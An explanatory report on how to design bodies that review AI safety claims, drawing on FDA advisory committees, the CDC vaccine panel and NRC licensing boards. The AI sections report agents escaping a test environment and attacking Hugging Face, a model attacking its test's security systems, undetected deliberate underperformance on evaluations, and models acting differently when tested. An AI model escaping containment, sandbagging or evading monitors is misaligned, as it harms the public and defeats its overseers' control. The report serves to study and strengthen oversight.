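# The institutional design of bodies that certify or judge AI safety claims

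## What an AI safety claim is and what a body can do with it

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or company practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make such claims when deciding whether to train a model, use it internally or release it. The risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and models that act against their makers' instructions. Developers have mostly checked these claims themselves, but outsiders are starting to take part. Since January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), has required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models free of charge (Fortune, 2026).

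Medicine, nuclear power, aviation and finance have long had bodies that examine a company's evidence on behalf of people who cannot examine it themselves. How to design such a body for AI depends a good deal on what the developer claims.

### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claims concern what a model can do. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by human experts, it assembled a chain of exploits that escaped the protections of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. One such success is enough to show that a capability exists. Developers would usually prefer to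 show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, which is much harder because a more skillful tester might have succeeded where the last one failed.

Claims about safeguards assume that a model has a dangerous ability and concern the barriers around it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also runs classifiers that look for abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. Its safety claim is that all these layers together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anyone judging that claim would want to know how often an attacker can retry and how often the other layers catch requests that Astra does not refuse.

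A different sort of claim is that a model does not pursue aims its makers did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement in behavior, but it may not be evidence about hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behavior cannot establish the absence of a hidden aim, since a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives this worry some support,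 reporting that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to do this, so the result shows that Astra can underperform undetected but not that it is inclined to. It still weakens what a clean test record can prove.

Finally, a company may claim that it followed its own published safety plan. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet SB 53, sets out risk tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases, including Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's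 AI safety law with latest model releases*). The watchdog had only the public documents, but a reviewer with access to company records could quickly find out whether OpenAI had assigned tiers without publishing them.

This kind of claim is in one way the easiest to check, because there is a text to check it against. But the company writes that text, so it can comply fully with a weak plan. The wording can also be unclear. In an earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) covered, the Midas Project and OpenAI read the same passage of the Preparedness Framework differently, and OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

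### Safety cases

Individual test results do not by themselves show whether a system is safe. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, regulators of nuclear power, petrochemicals and transport began to doubt that compliance with design rules made a plant safe. Engineers in these industries responded with the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how the method could apply to AI. It divides a safety case into four parts: the scope (which system, in which setting), the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. An objective might be to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The reviewer presumes that the system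 is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

Google DeepMind has claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, cannot cause severe harm by "scheming", that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The conclusion follows if two premises hold. The first is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supported the second premise with the model's results on a set of test tasks. It supported the first largely by a comparison with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company.

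The comparison with employees is the weakest part of the argument, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case one bad change passed ordinary checks without exceptional stealth. These are good examples, but both were accidents, and a saboteur has to hide an intention as well as an error. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash exceeds it, with an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, and one counter-example is enough to put the premise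 in doubt. The reviewers found moderate support in the test results for the claim that the model does poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use.

Some engineers in the industries that invented safety cases think they give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They still have a more modest advantage for a reviewing body, which can test each step of a written argument.

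### Advising, certifying and adjudicating

An advisory body gives an opinion, and somebody else decides. Barrett and colleagues' review of a DeepMind safety case was advice in its loosest form. They let DeepMind comment on a draft, but the company had no duty to act on the review, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written similar reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

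To certify a product or practice is to examine it and declare that it meets a standard. Nuclear regulators do this when they approve an operator's safety case before licensing a plant. Certification is difficult for AI because few agreed standards exist, and SB 53 leaves each company to set its own.

To adjudicate is to decide between opposed claims after hearing both sides. California put a safety claim before a court on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its experimental tests, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, according to the Los Angeles Times'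 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). A lawsuit like this comes after the damage, but a hearing could in principle be held before a release, with opponents arguing a "risk case" against the developer's safety case.

### Choosing the members

Expertise, accountability and representativeness are competing principles for choosing a body's members. Expertise means choosing members for their knowledge of the subject. Accountability means that the members, or the body, must answer to someone who can review, correct or remove them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, a competent forum can demand reasons for it, and that forum can impose consequences. Representativeness means choosing members who resemble, or speak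 for, the people affected.

Defining "severe harm" calls for a representative body, not just an expert one. DeepMind had left the term undefined, having written elsewhere that society should settle the definition. The reviewers needed a figure to work with, so they chose one from the literature: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. All six had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, which qualified them to judge whether the stealth tests were any good but gave them no special standing to say how many deaths count as severe.

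Choosing between a company's own reviewers and a public agency involves a tradeoff between expertise and accountability. Internal reviewers know the product and can see everything, but they answer to the company. An agency answers to the public but may need years to find people who understand the systems. The Midas Project is a fair example of representativeness without accountability. It describes itself as working to make AI benefit everybody, but the public had no part in choosing its staff and cannot dismiss them.

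### Five design choices

The choice of members is only part of a body's design. Five questions bring out most of the rest:

- Who appoints the members? An auditor whom the audited company selects has a reason to be lenient, which is that the company may select it again.
- Who pays? Money can come from the judged company, the industry as a whole, the state or a charity, and whoever provides it can usually stop.
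- What may the body see? Access runs from public documents, through queries to the model, up to the model's internals, company records and staff.
- Does the ruling bind? A finding may block a release, trigger a fine, or go into a report that the company is free to shelve.
- Who can overrule or dismiss the body? This power can correct a bad judge, and it can also punish a good one.

The answers determine whether a body is independent, meaning that the party it judges cannot reward, punish, choose or silence it. They also affect the risk of capture, in which a body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Different answers produce different institutions. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a state approves to check AI systems against set safety goals. A self-regulatory organization gets its funds from an industry and sets and enforces rules for its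 members, usually under a government agency's supervision. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, from aircraft certification to company accounts, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). Governments tended to take a larger role where the risks were severe or uncertain, the checking was costly and the information was sensitive. The researchers therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to an AI model's internals, and that private firms under public oversight handle governance and security audits. The study gives this recommendation only limited support because it describes what the regimes do and did not measure which of them work.

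### Why AI claims are hard to judge

Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Buhl and colleagues add that some of this knowledge is tacit and hard to hand over even when a law requires it. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. If it hires them from the developers, it gains their knowledge but also takes on staff who are loyal to those companies.

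The evidence is also secret, often for good reasons. Model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) are valuable to thieves, detailed security documents would help attackers, and privacy law restricts some training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, and that someone outside the company has to see the material and report on it.

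A fixed test makes a poor permanent standard for certification. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that test material might have entered the model's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Rost notes that recent models can also detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

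A safety claim covers the system that was tested, and that system can change after release. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 it logged the addition of an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation (OpenAI 2026). Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. The model may stay the same while the company gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or changes its standing instructions, and the risk changes as a result. Barrett and colleagues point out that awareness of its situation makes a model more useful, so developers are working to add this ability, while a safety case like DeepMind's relies on the model lacking it. A certificate for such a system needs an expiry date, or a list of the changes that cancel it. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues require a new one after additional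 training that uses more than a tenth of the original pre-training compute.

### The AI Assurance Levels

No examination removes all doubt, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much remains. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) link the confidence an audit can support to the access the auditors had. The proposal comes from people with a stake in more auditing. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that launched with the paper, and several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate models.

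| Level | Length | Access to the systems | Access to the company | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, an organization chart, some internal information on the audited system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs | Safety cases, decision records, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
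| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of the internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal safety messages | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of weights, data and hardware | Several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

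An AAL-1 auditor might conclude after three weeks that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An AAL-2 auditor could say that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The claim that a company kept to its plan therefore calls for AAL-2, since an AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word. The review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months but relied mainly on published documents, so it had less access than AAL-1 provides.

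Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and guessed that they might become feasible in early and late 2027, respectively, if heavy investment began soon. At AAL-1, auditors need only disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and from AAL-3 upward someone other than the audited company must provide the money.

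Claims about a model's hidden aims fit the scheme least well. An AAL-3 auditor could study the model's internal workings, which Seth and Sankarapu consider necessary evidence, but they judge that the science of reading those workings is not yet mature enough to verify such claims. More access would help auditors check most of the other claims, but for these they could have complete access and still lack a method.

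## Expert committees: the advisers who vote on US drugs

Drug regulators, like AI reviewers, have to judge a company's claims largely on evidence the company produced. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), staff scientists review the company's data. For some decisions the agency also convenes an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. The panel questions the company and the agency's reviewers, normally in public, and then usually votes. The FDA makes the decision and does not have to follow the vote.

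### Who gets a seat

The FDA publishes calls for nominations, and anyone may nominate a candidate, including themselves. The commissioner then appoints members, normally for terms of up to four years. Most seats go to physicians, scientists and statisticians. A consumer representative usually has a vote, and so does a patient representative when the committee has one. An industry representative joins the discussion but has no vote, and represents drug companies in general rather than the one whose product is under review.

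The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs these panels and most others that advise the federal government. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. Agencies have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as balance.

A member with a financial stake in the outcome normally cannot take part. The FDA can waive this rule when its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest, but it must disclose the waiver. The exception exists because, in a narrow specialty, the people who know most about a disease have often run trials for the companies that make drugs for it.

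The agency can also influence who votes at a particular meeting by adding temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, a study of 88 meetings, counted 658 temporary members among 1,315 participants, or about half. The majority view of the temporary members matched the FDA's later action in 87.5 percent of meetings, compared with 80.7 percent for the permanent members. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it. But a company or agency with the same power could use it to get a friendly panel.

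Members of the public can speak before the vote. Leah Rand of Harvard Medical School and colleagues counted 1,481 testimonies at 155 voting meetings between 2015 and 2023, according to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*. Patients and their relatives made up 48 percent of the speakers and clinicians 21 percent. Unsurprisingly, most speakers wanted approval. People who already have a disease have a strong reason to come, while the people a drug will harm don't yet know who they are. An open hearing on an AI model would probably also tilt toward its keenest users.

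### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers the 376 FDA committee meetings that held a vote from 2008 through 2015. The agency acted against the advice 22 percent of the time. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only the committees on human drugs, from 2010 to 2021. Of 409 meetings, 298 produced a vote that the researchers could compare with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency's action matched the vote in 262 of them, or 88 percent.

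The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its committees are more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely than its committees to approve new products. Daval and colleagues found that when the two differed on a new drug, the FDA had usually approved it after a vote against (20 cases) rather than refused it after a vote in favor (5 cases). Most of the difference seems to come from how long the researchers waited before checking the FDA's decisions.

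| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a vote in favor | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a vote against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

A year after the votes, the FDA had followed votes for and against about equally often. It later approved more drugs from both groups. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a vote in favor and 700 days after a vote against. A company may well have run another trial in those 700 days, so many of these approvals did not really overrule the advisers. However, the FDA rarely asked the advisers to review the new evidence, and held a second vote on only eight drugs. Six of those had lost the first vote and won the second. The FDA approved all eight.

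The studies differ most on safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. Zhang told RAPS, for its article *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, that the FDA departed from its advisers after 13 of 27 such meetings and was the less restrictive side in 12 of the 13. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 safety votes. Zhang's team covered other medical products as well as drugs, and it counted any action the FDA had not taken within a year as a disagreement. That measure would make a slow agency look worse, perhaps rightly, since people go on taking the product in the meantime.

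Zhang also reported that disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. It was not associated with members' conflicts of interest, media coverage or statements by public speakers. The result on conflicts does not rule out bias, because it compares the committee with the agency, and the two would still agree if both leaned toward industry.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the 88 percent match: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organize the committee in a way that favors the result it wants. The match therefore doesn't show that the committees decide 88 percent of cases. The FDA writes the committee's question, which is one way it could influence the result. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, it asked whether approval should wait for the results of further trials. The advisers said it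 should, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

The FDA also decides whether to consult its committees at all, which may be its most important power over them. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third Pfizer dose for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorized it without calling the committee back. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he wanted to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs.

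An agency that chooses when to consult its advisers can avoid an unwelcome vote by not asking for one. An AI panel would therefore benefit from review triggers set in advance, such as a developer's own finding that a model has reached its highest risk tier. OpenAI published such a finding for GPT-6 Astra, so a rule like this could have been applied in that case.

### Aducanumab

The best-known clash between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. A later analysis with more data showed a modest slowing of decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug works. Ten of the eleven voting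 members said no, and one was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway by a different route, its accelerated approval program, which lets the agency accept an effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted that effect as grounds for approval. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said it might be the "worst approval decision" by the FDA that he could remember. Some of the three complained that the agency had told the committee it would not use amyloid in this way.

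The FDA broke no rule by departing from the vote, and accelerated approval is a lawful program with a reasonable purpose. The strongest objection seems to be that the agency based its decision on a different question from the one the committee had answered, and never put that question to the committee. The members could not call a new meeting or demand an explanation, so resigning was their only meaningful protest.

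The vote did have some effect. The controversy led Kesselheim and his co-authors to study how often the FDA overrules its committees, and they found that it approved a new drug against its committee's vote about once a year. Daval and colleagues cite the case as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling advisers without adequate justification. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. For an AI panel, two modest rules would address most of the problem: the agency must publish its reasons when it departs from a vote, and it must return to the panel if the grounds for its decision change.

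### When a larger panel helps

Committees have a mathematical argument in their favor, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* members (an odd number) picks the correct one with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

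where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. One member who is right 60 percent of the time is only a little better than a coin. Eleven such members reach a correct majority about 75 percent of the time, and 101 of them about 98 percent.

This result, the jury theorem, also means that adding members reduces accuracy just as much when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each member is right only 40 percent of the time, a panel of eleven is right about 25 percent of the time and a panel of 101 about 2 percent. A large committee is therefore a bad choice for questions that experts tend to get wrong, and it is hard to know in advance which questions those are. Whether a model has a hidden aim might be one of them, since a clean test record could lead most members to the same wrong answer.

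The assumption of unrelated mistakes matters even more for AI, because so many of the experts work for the same few companies. Suppose the same eleven members, each right 60 percent of the time, come from three companies, which supply four, four and three members. If colleagues always vote together, the panel effectively has three votes, and the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If six of the eleven always vote together, they decide every outcome, and the panel is no more accurate than a single member. These are extreme cases, since real colleagues do disagree, but they show how quickly shared opinions reduce the benefit of extra members.

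A conflict-of-interest rule would catch only part of this. Someone who left a developer three years ago and sold their shares has no financial stake, but may still share the company's assumptions about which tests matter. Academic researchers are less likely to be paid by developers, but often have to rely on the test results that developers publish.

Errors in the evidence are harder still to deal with. If the developer's data mislead every member in one case out of five, a panel can never be right more than 80 percent of the time, even with a thousand excellent members. This could easily happen with AI. For example, a panel that knew only Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could have been unanimous and wrong if test material had leaked into the model's training data.

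The FDA's system has a partial defense against this, because its staff can reanalyze a company's trial data. The aducanumab committee saw a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had written together, which could have misled all eleven members. But the members also had two trials that contradicted each other and a critical review by an FDA statistician. An AI panel would need something similar, such as outside evaluators who run their own tests on the model, or advocates who argue opposing sides, as in court. Without it, any experts added to the panel would mostly be relying on the same document.

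### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

The official who oversees a committee can also deprive it of expertise. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines Americans should get and when. Its votes carry more weight than those of an FDA drug committee, because most private insurers must cover a vaccine without charge once the CDC's director has adopted the committee's recommendation.

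On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He had called them a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", in effect accusing them of capture, according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). If the accusation had been true, the dismissal would have been a proper use of accountability, since a minister in an elected government would have been removing advisers who no longer served the public. But a health secretary can just as easily use the same power to dismiss a committee that has done nothing wrong.

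Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later. Choosing a member had previously taken about two years, with a wide search for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new committee and several changes to vaccine policy in court.

The main issue in the case was the balance rule. On March 16, 2026, a federal judge in Boston granted the groups much of what they wanted while the case continues. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, reviewed each member's qualifications and found that only six of fifteen appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a pediatric cardiologist and a professor of operations management. The government argued that all the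 members had advanced degrees and together covered a wide range of clinical and research fields. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but held that this was not enough for a committee whose specific job is vaccines.

That reading seems sensible, and it gives the balance rule more force than its vague wording suggests. A panel on AI safety claims made up of distinguished economists and physicists could fail the same test. The ruling is provisional, though, and Murphy noted that the government had offered little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, so a fuller record might help some of the members.

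The order blocked 13 of the appointees, suspended the new committee's votes and stopped a cut in the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines. The government appealed only the part about the appointees. At a hearing on October 6, the chief judge of the appeals court, David Barron, said the order did not explain the legal justification for blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government's lawyer told the court that Kennedy was reluctant to name new members in case they were blocked too.

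By the time of the hearing, the committee had canceled two meetings, and a third, planned for later in October, was in doubt. Its charter had lapsed in the spring because the CDC missed a deadline for public notice (Federal Register, 2026), and the agency had to re-establish the committee in May. In the fall the CDC was taking nominations, but Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reported that Kennedy had seated no replacements.

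In August 2026 the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for adults aged 50 and over, but most private insurers do not have to pay for it without a committee vote. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for his. Because of how coverage rules follow the calendar, a recommendation in January 2027 might not oblige insurers to pay until January 2029. Physicians' groups have written their own vaccine guidance in the meantime. This keeps expert advice available, but the groups answer to their members and their guidance does not bind insurers.

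The court could remove members it thought unqualified, but it left the choice of new ones to the official whose choices had caused the problem. Members serve overlapping terms of up to four years, which normally prevents one official from replacing everyone at once, but the terms do not protect members whom the official can dismiss early. The new charter again lets the health secretary choose every member, including the chair. An AI panel under a single minister or agency head would have the same weakness. A rule that members can be removed only for misconduct or incapacity would make a mass dismissal much harder.

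Members' pay also affects who can serve. The CDC budgets $42,750 a year for the fees and travel of up to 19 members, or about $2,250 each, so members have to earn their living elsewhere. In medicine they usually work for a university or a hospital, but in AI they would often work for a developer, a company that builds on a developer's models, or a laboratory that a developer funds. An AI panel would probably have to pay its members salaries they could live on to keep them independent.

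### One seat per field

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a small private body, intended to solve several of these problems at once, that would judge how AI developers answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? The body would publish each answer with its verdict and reasons, alongside the developer's unedited response.

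The panel would have five to seven members. One would come from AI safety research, one from public health or another field with long experience of accountability, one from institutional investment, one from law or supervision, and one from a sector that uses AI, such as hospitals or banks. No developer or fund that the panel judges would have a seat.

The panel would not rule on technical questions, and the proposal states that it "does not certify safety". Its design would be poor for such questions because only one member is sure to know much about AI. The others would defer to that person or guess, so the jury theorem would offer little help. An answer passes if it contains a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop the system, which the company has either used or tested under independent observation. The company can also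 meet the last requirement by honestly admitting that it has done neither. A lawyer or an investor can check most of that as well as an engineer can, and people from five professions are less likely to share a blind spot.

The drawback is that the panel would judge the least technical part of a safety claim. A company could pass with a dangerous model if it named its decision-maker and published its numbers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the scheme as a start. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

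Participating developers and investors would pay a levy into a common pool, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent. The panel would therefore need at least five contributors before it could open, and it would have two years of funding before its first judgment. This would protect it against a single angry funder, but the pool is voluntary and several funders could leave together.

Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of their fellow members could remove them. Under that rule, no minister could have dismissed the 17 vaccine advisers. But the rule would also protect a bad panel, since a captured majority could stay in place and remove a lone member who objected. The proposal does not settle who appoints the members, and the power to appoint mattered most in the vaccine case. The main safeguards against a bad panel are that it must publish its funding,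 decisions and mistakes every year, and that it dissolves if no developer or fund has taken part after two years.

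## Courts with technical judges: nuclear licensing boards and the science court

A court gives an opponent the job of arguing against the other side, along with the right to see its documents, challenge its evidence and get a written answer. Nobody at an FDA committee meeting has the job of arguing against the drug. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and nuclear waste sites, has courts of this kind, with scientists and engineers among the judges. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, set up the first of them in the 1960s.

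### How a licensing board works

When a company applies to build or run a reactor, the NRC's technical staff review the application. If an opponent qualifies for a hearing, three judges from the agency's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel hear the dispute. One is usually a lawyer experienced in running hearings, and the other two are experts in the technical subjects at issue, according to the NRC's *ASLBP Responsibilities*. The judges are NRC employees but take no part in the staff's review. The commissioners who head the agency appoint the judges and can review their decisions.

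The opponent may be a resident, a state or local government, a Native American tribe or a citizens' group. It must have standing, meaning the license could harm its interests. In reactor cases the NRC generally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles of the reactor has standing. The opponent must also offer at least one admissible contention, a specific objection to the application, backed by facts or expert opinion. A general claim that nuclear power is dangerous would fail, but a claim that the flood estimate leaves out an upstream dam could pass if an engineer supported it and the omission mattered to the license.

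Both sides then disclose relevant documents and file written testimony. At the hearing, the judges themselves question the sworn witnesses, and the parties' lawyers can cross-examine them only in some cases. The applicant normally has the burden of proof, so it loses any point on which the evidence is evenly balanced. The board explains its ruling in a detailed written decision, which the losing party can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court.

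Technical judges are most useful when a case depends on a number. In the early 2000s a group of utilities wanted to store spent reactor fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, near a route that F-16 fighters used. The state of Utah objected that a jet might hit the site. In 2003 a licensing board put the yearly probability of a crash at more than four in a million, above the limit of one in a million, and blocked the license. The utilities then argued more narrowly that very few crashes would break open a storage cask, and in 2005 the board accepted this by two votes to one. Judges who could not follow the calculations would have had to choose between the two sides' experts on trust. The case was easier than most AI cases, though, because the board had years of flight and crash records.

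### Yucca Mountain

The best-known licensing board ruling concerned Yucca Mountain, a ridge in Nevada that Congress had chosen as the burial site for the country's spent reactor fuel. The Department of Energy applied to the NRC in 2008 for permission to build there. Nevada had fought the project for decades and raised most of the nearly 300 contentions that the boards admitted.

In March 2010, under President Obama, the department asked to withdraw its application permanently. The energy secretary argued that the site was not a workable option, but did not claim that it was unsafe. Nevada welcomed the request, while Washington State and South Carolina, which were holding nuclear waste awaiting disposal, opposed it.

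On June 29, 2010, an NRC licensing board of two lawyers and an engineer refused to let the Department of Energy withdraw its application to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. Congress had ordered the department to submit the application and the NRC to decide it on its merits, and the judges held that the department could not end that process by changing its mind. The president supported the withdrawal, so the ruling is good evidence that the board was independent of the department.

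The board was much less independent of the commissioners. They took more than fourteen months to act on its ruling, and meanwhile the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, a former aide to a Nevada senator who opposed the site, had the staff start closing down their technical review. In September 2011 the commissioners announced that they had split evenly on whether to overturn the ruling, so it stood. But in the same order they told the board to wrap up its work because money was running out, and the judges suspended the case at the end of the month.

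A federal appeals court ordered the NRC in August 2013 to resume work with the roughly $11 million it still had. The staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015 and found that the design met most of the requirements, but they recommended against authorizing construction because the department had not secured the necessary land and water rights. Congress provided no money for the hearing, and a decade after the suspension no board had heard the evidence on Nevada's contentions.

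An AI court could lose its power in the same way, without anyone reversing its decisions. A fixed deadline for appeals and funding set aside for each case before it starts would help. The right to go to an outside court seems even more important, since it took one to make the NRC resume work.

### Faster nuclear hearings

Contested hearings have often taken years. In *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the law firm Orrick called the process formalistic, lengthy and costly, with long litigation over issues that have little bearing on safety. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to work faster. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further, allowing at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor.

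The biggest change to hearings came on November 3, 2026, when the NRC published a rule covering cases it announces from December 3 onward. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three hearing tracks. The NRC expects the simplest cases to finish in under six months and the others in about 11 to 13.5 months. Hearings will begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, instead of waiting, as they did in most cases, for the staff to finish their review. Parties no longer have to disclose nonpublic drafts or certain internal communications, and the staff no longer have to compile a hearing file.

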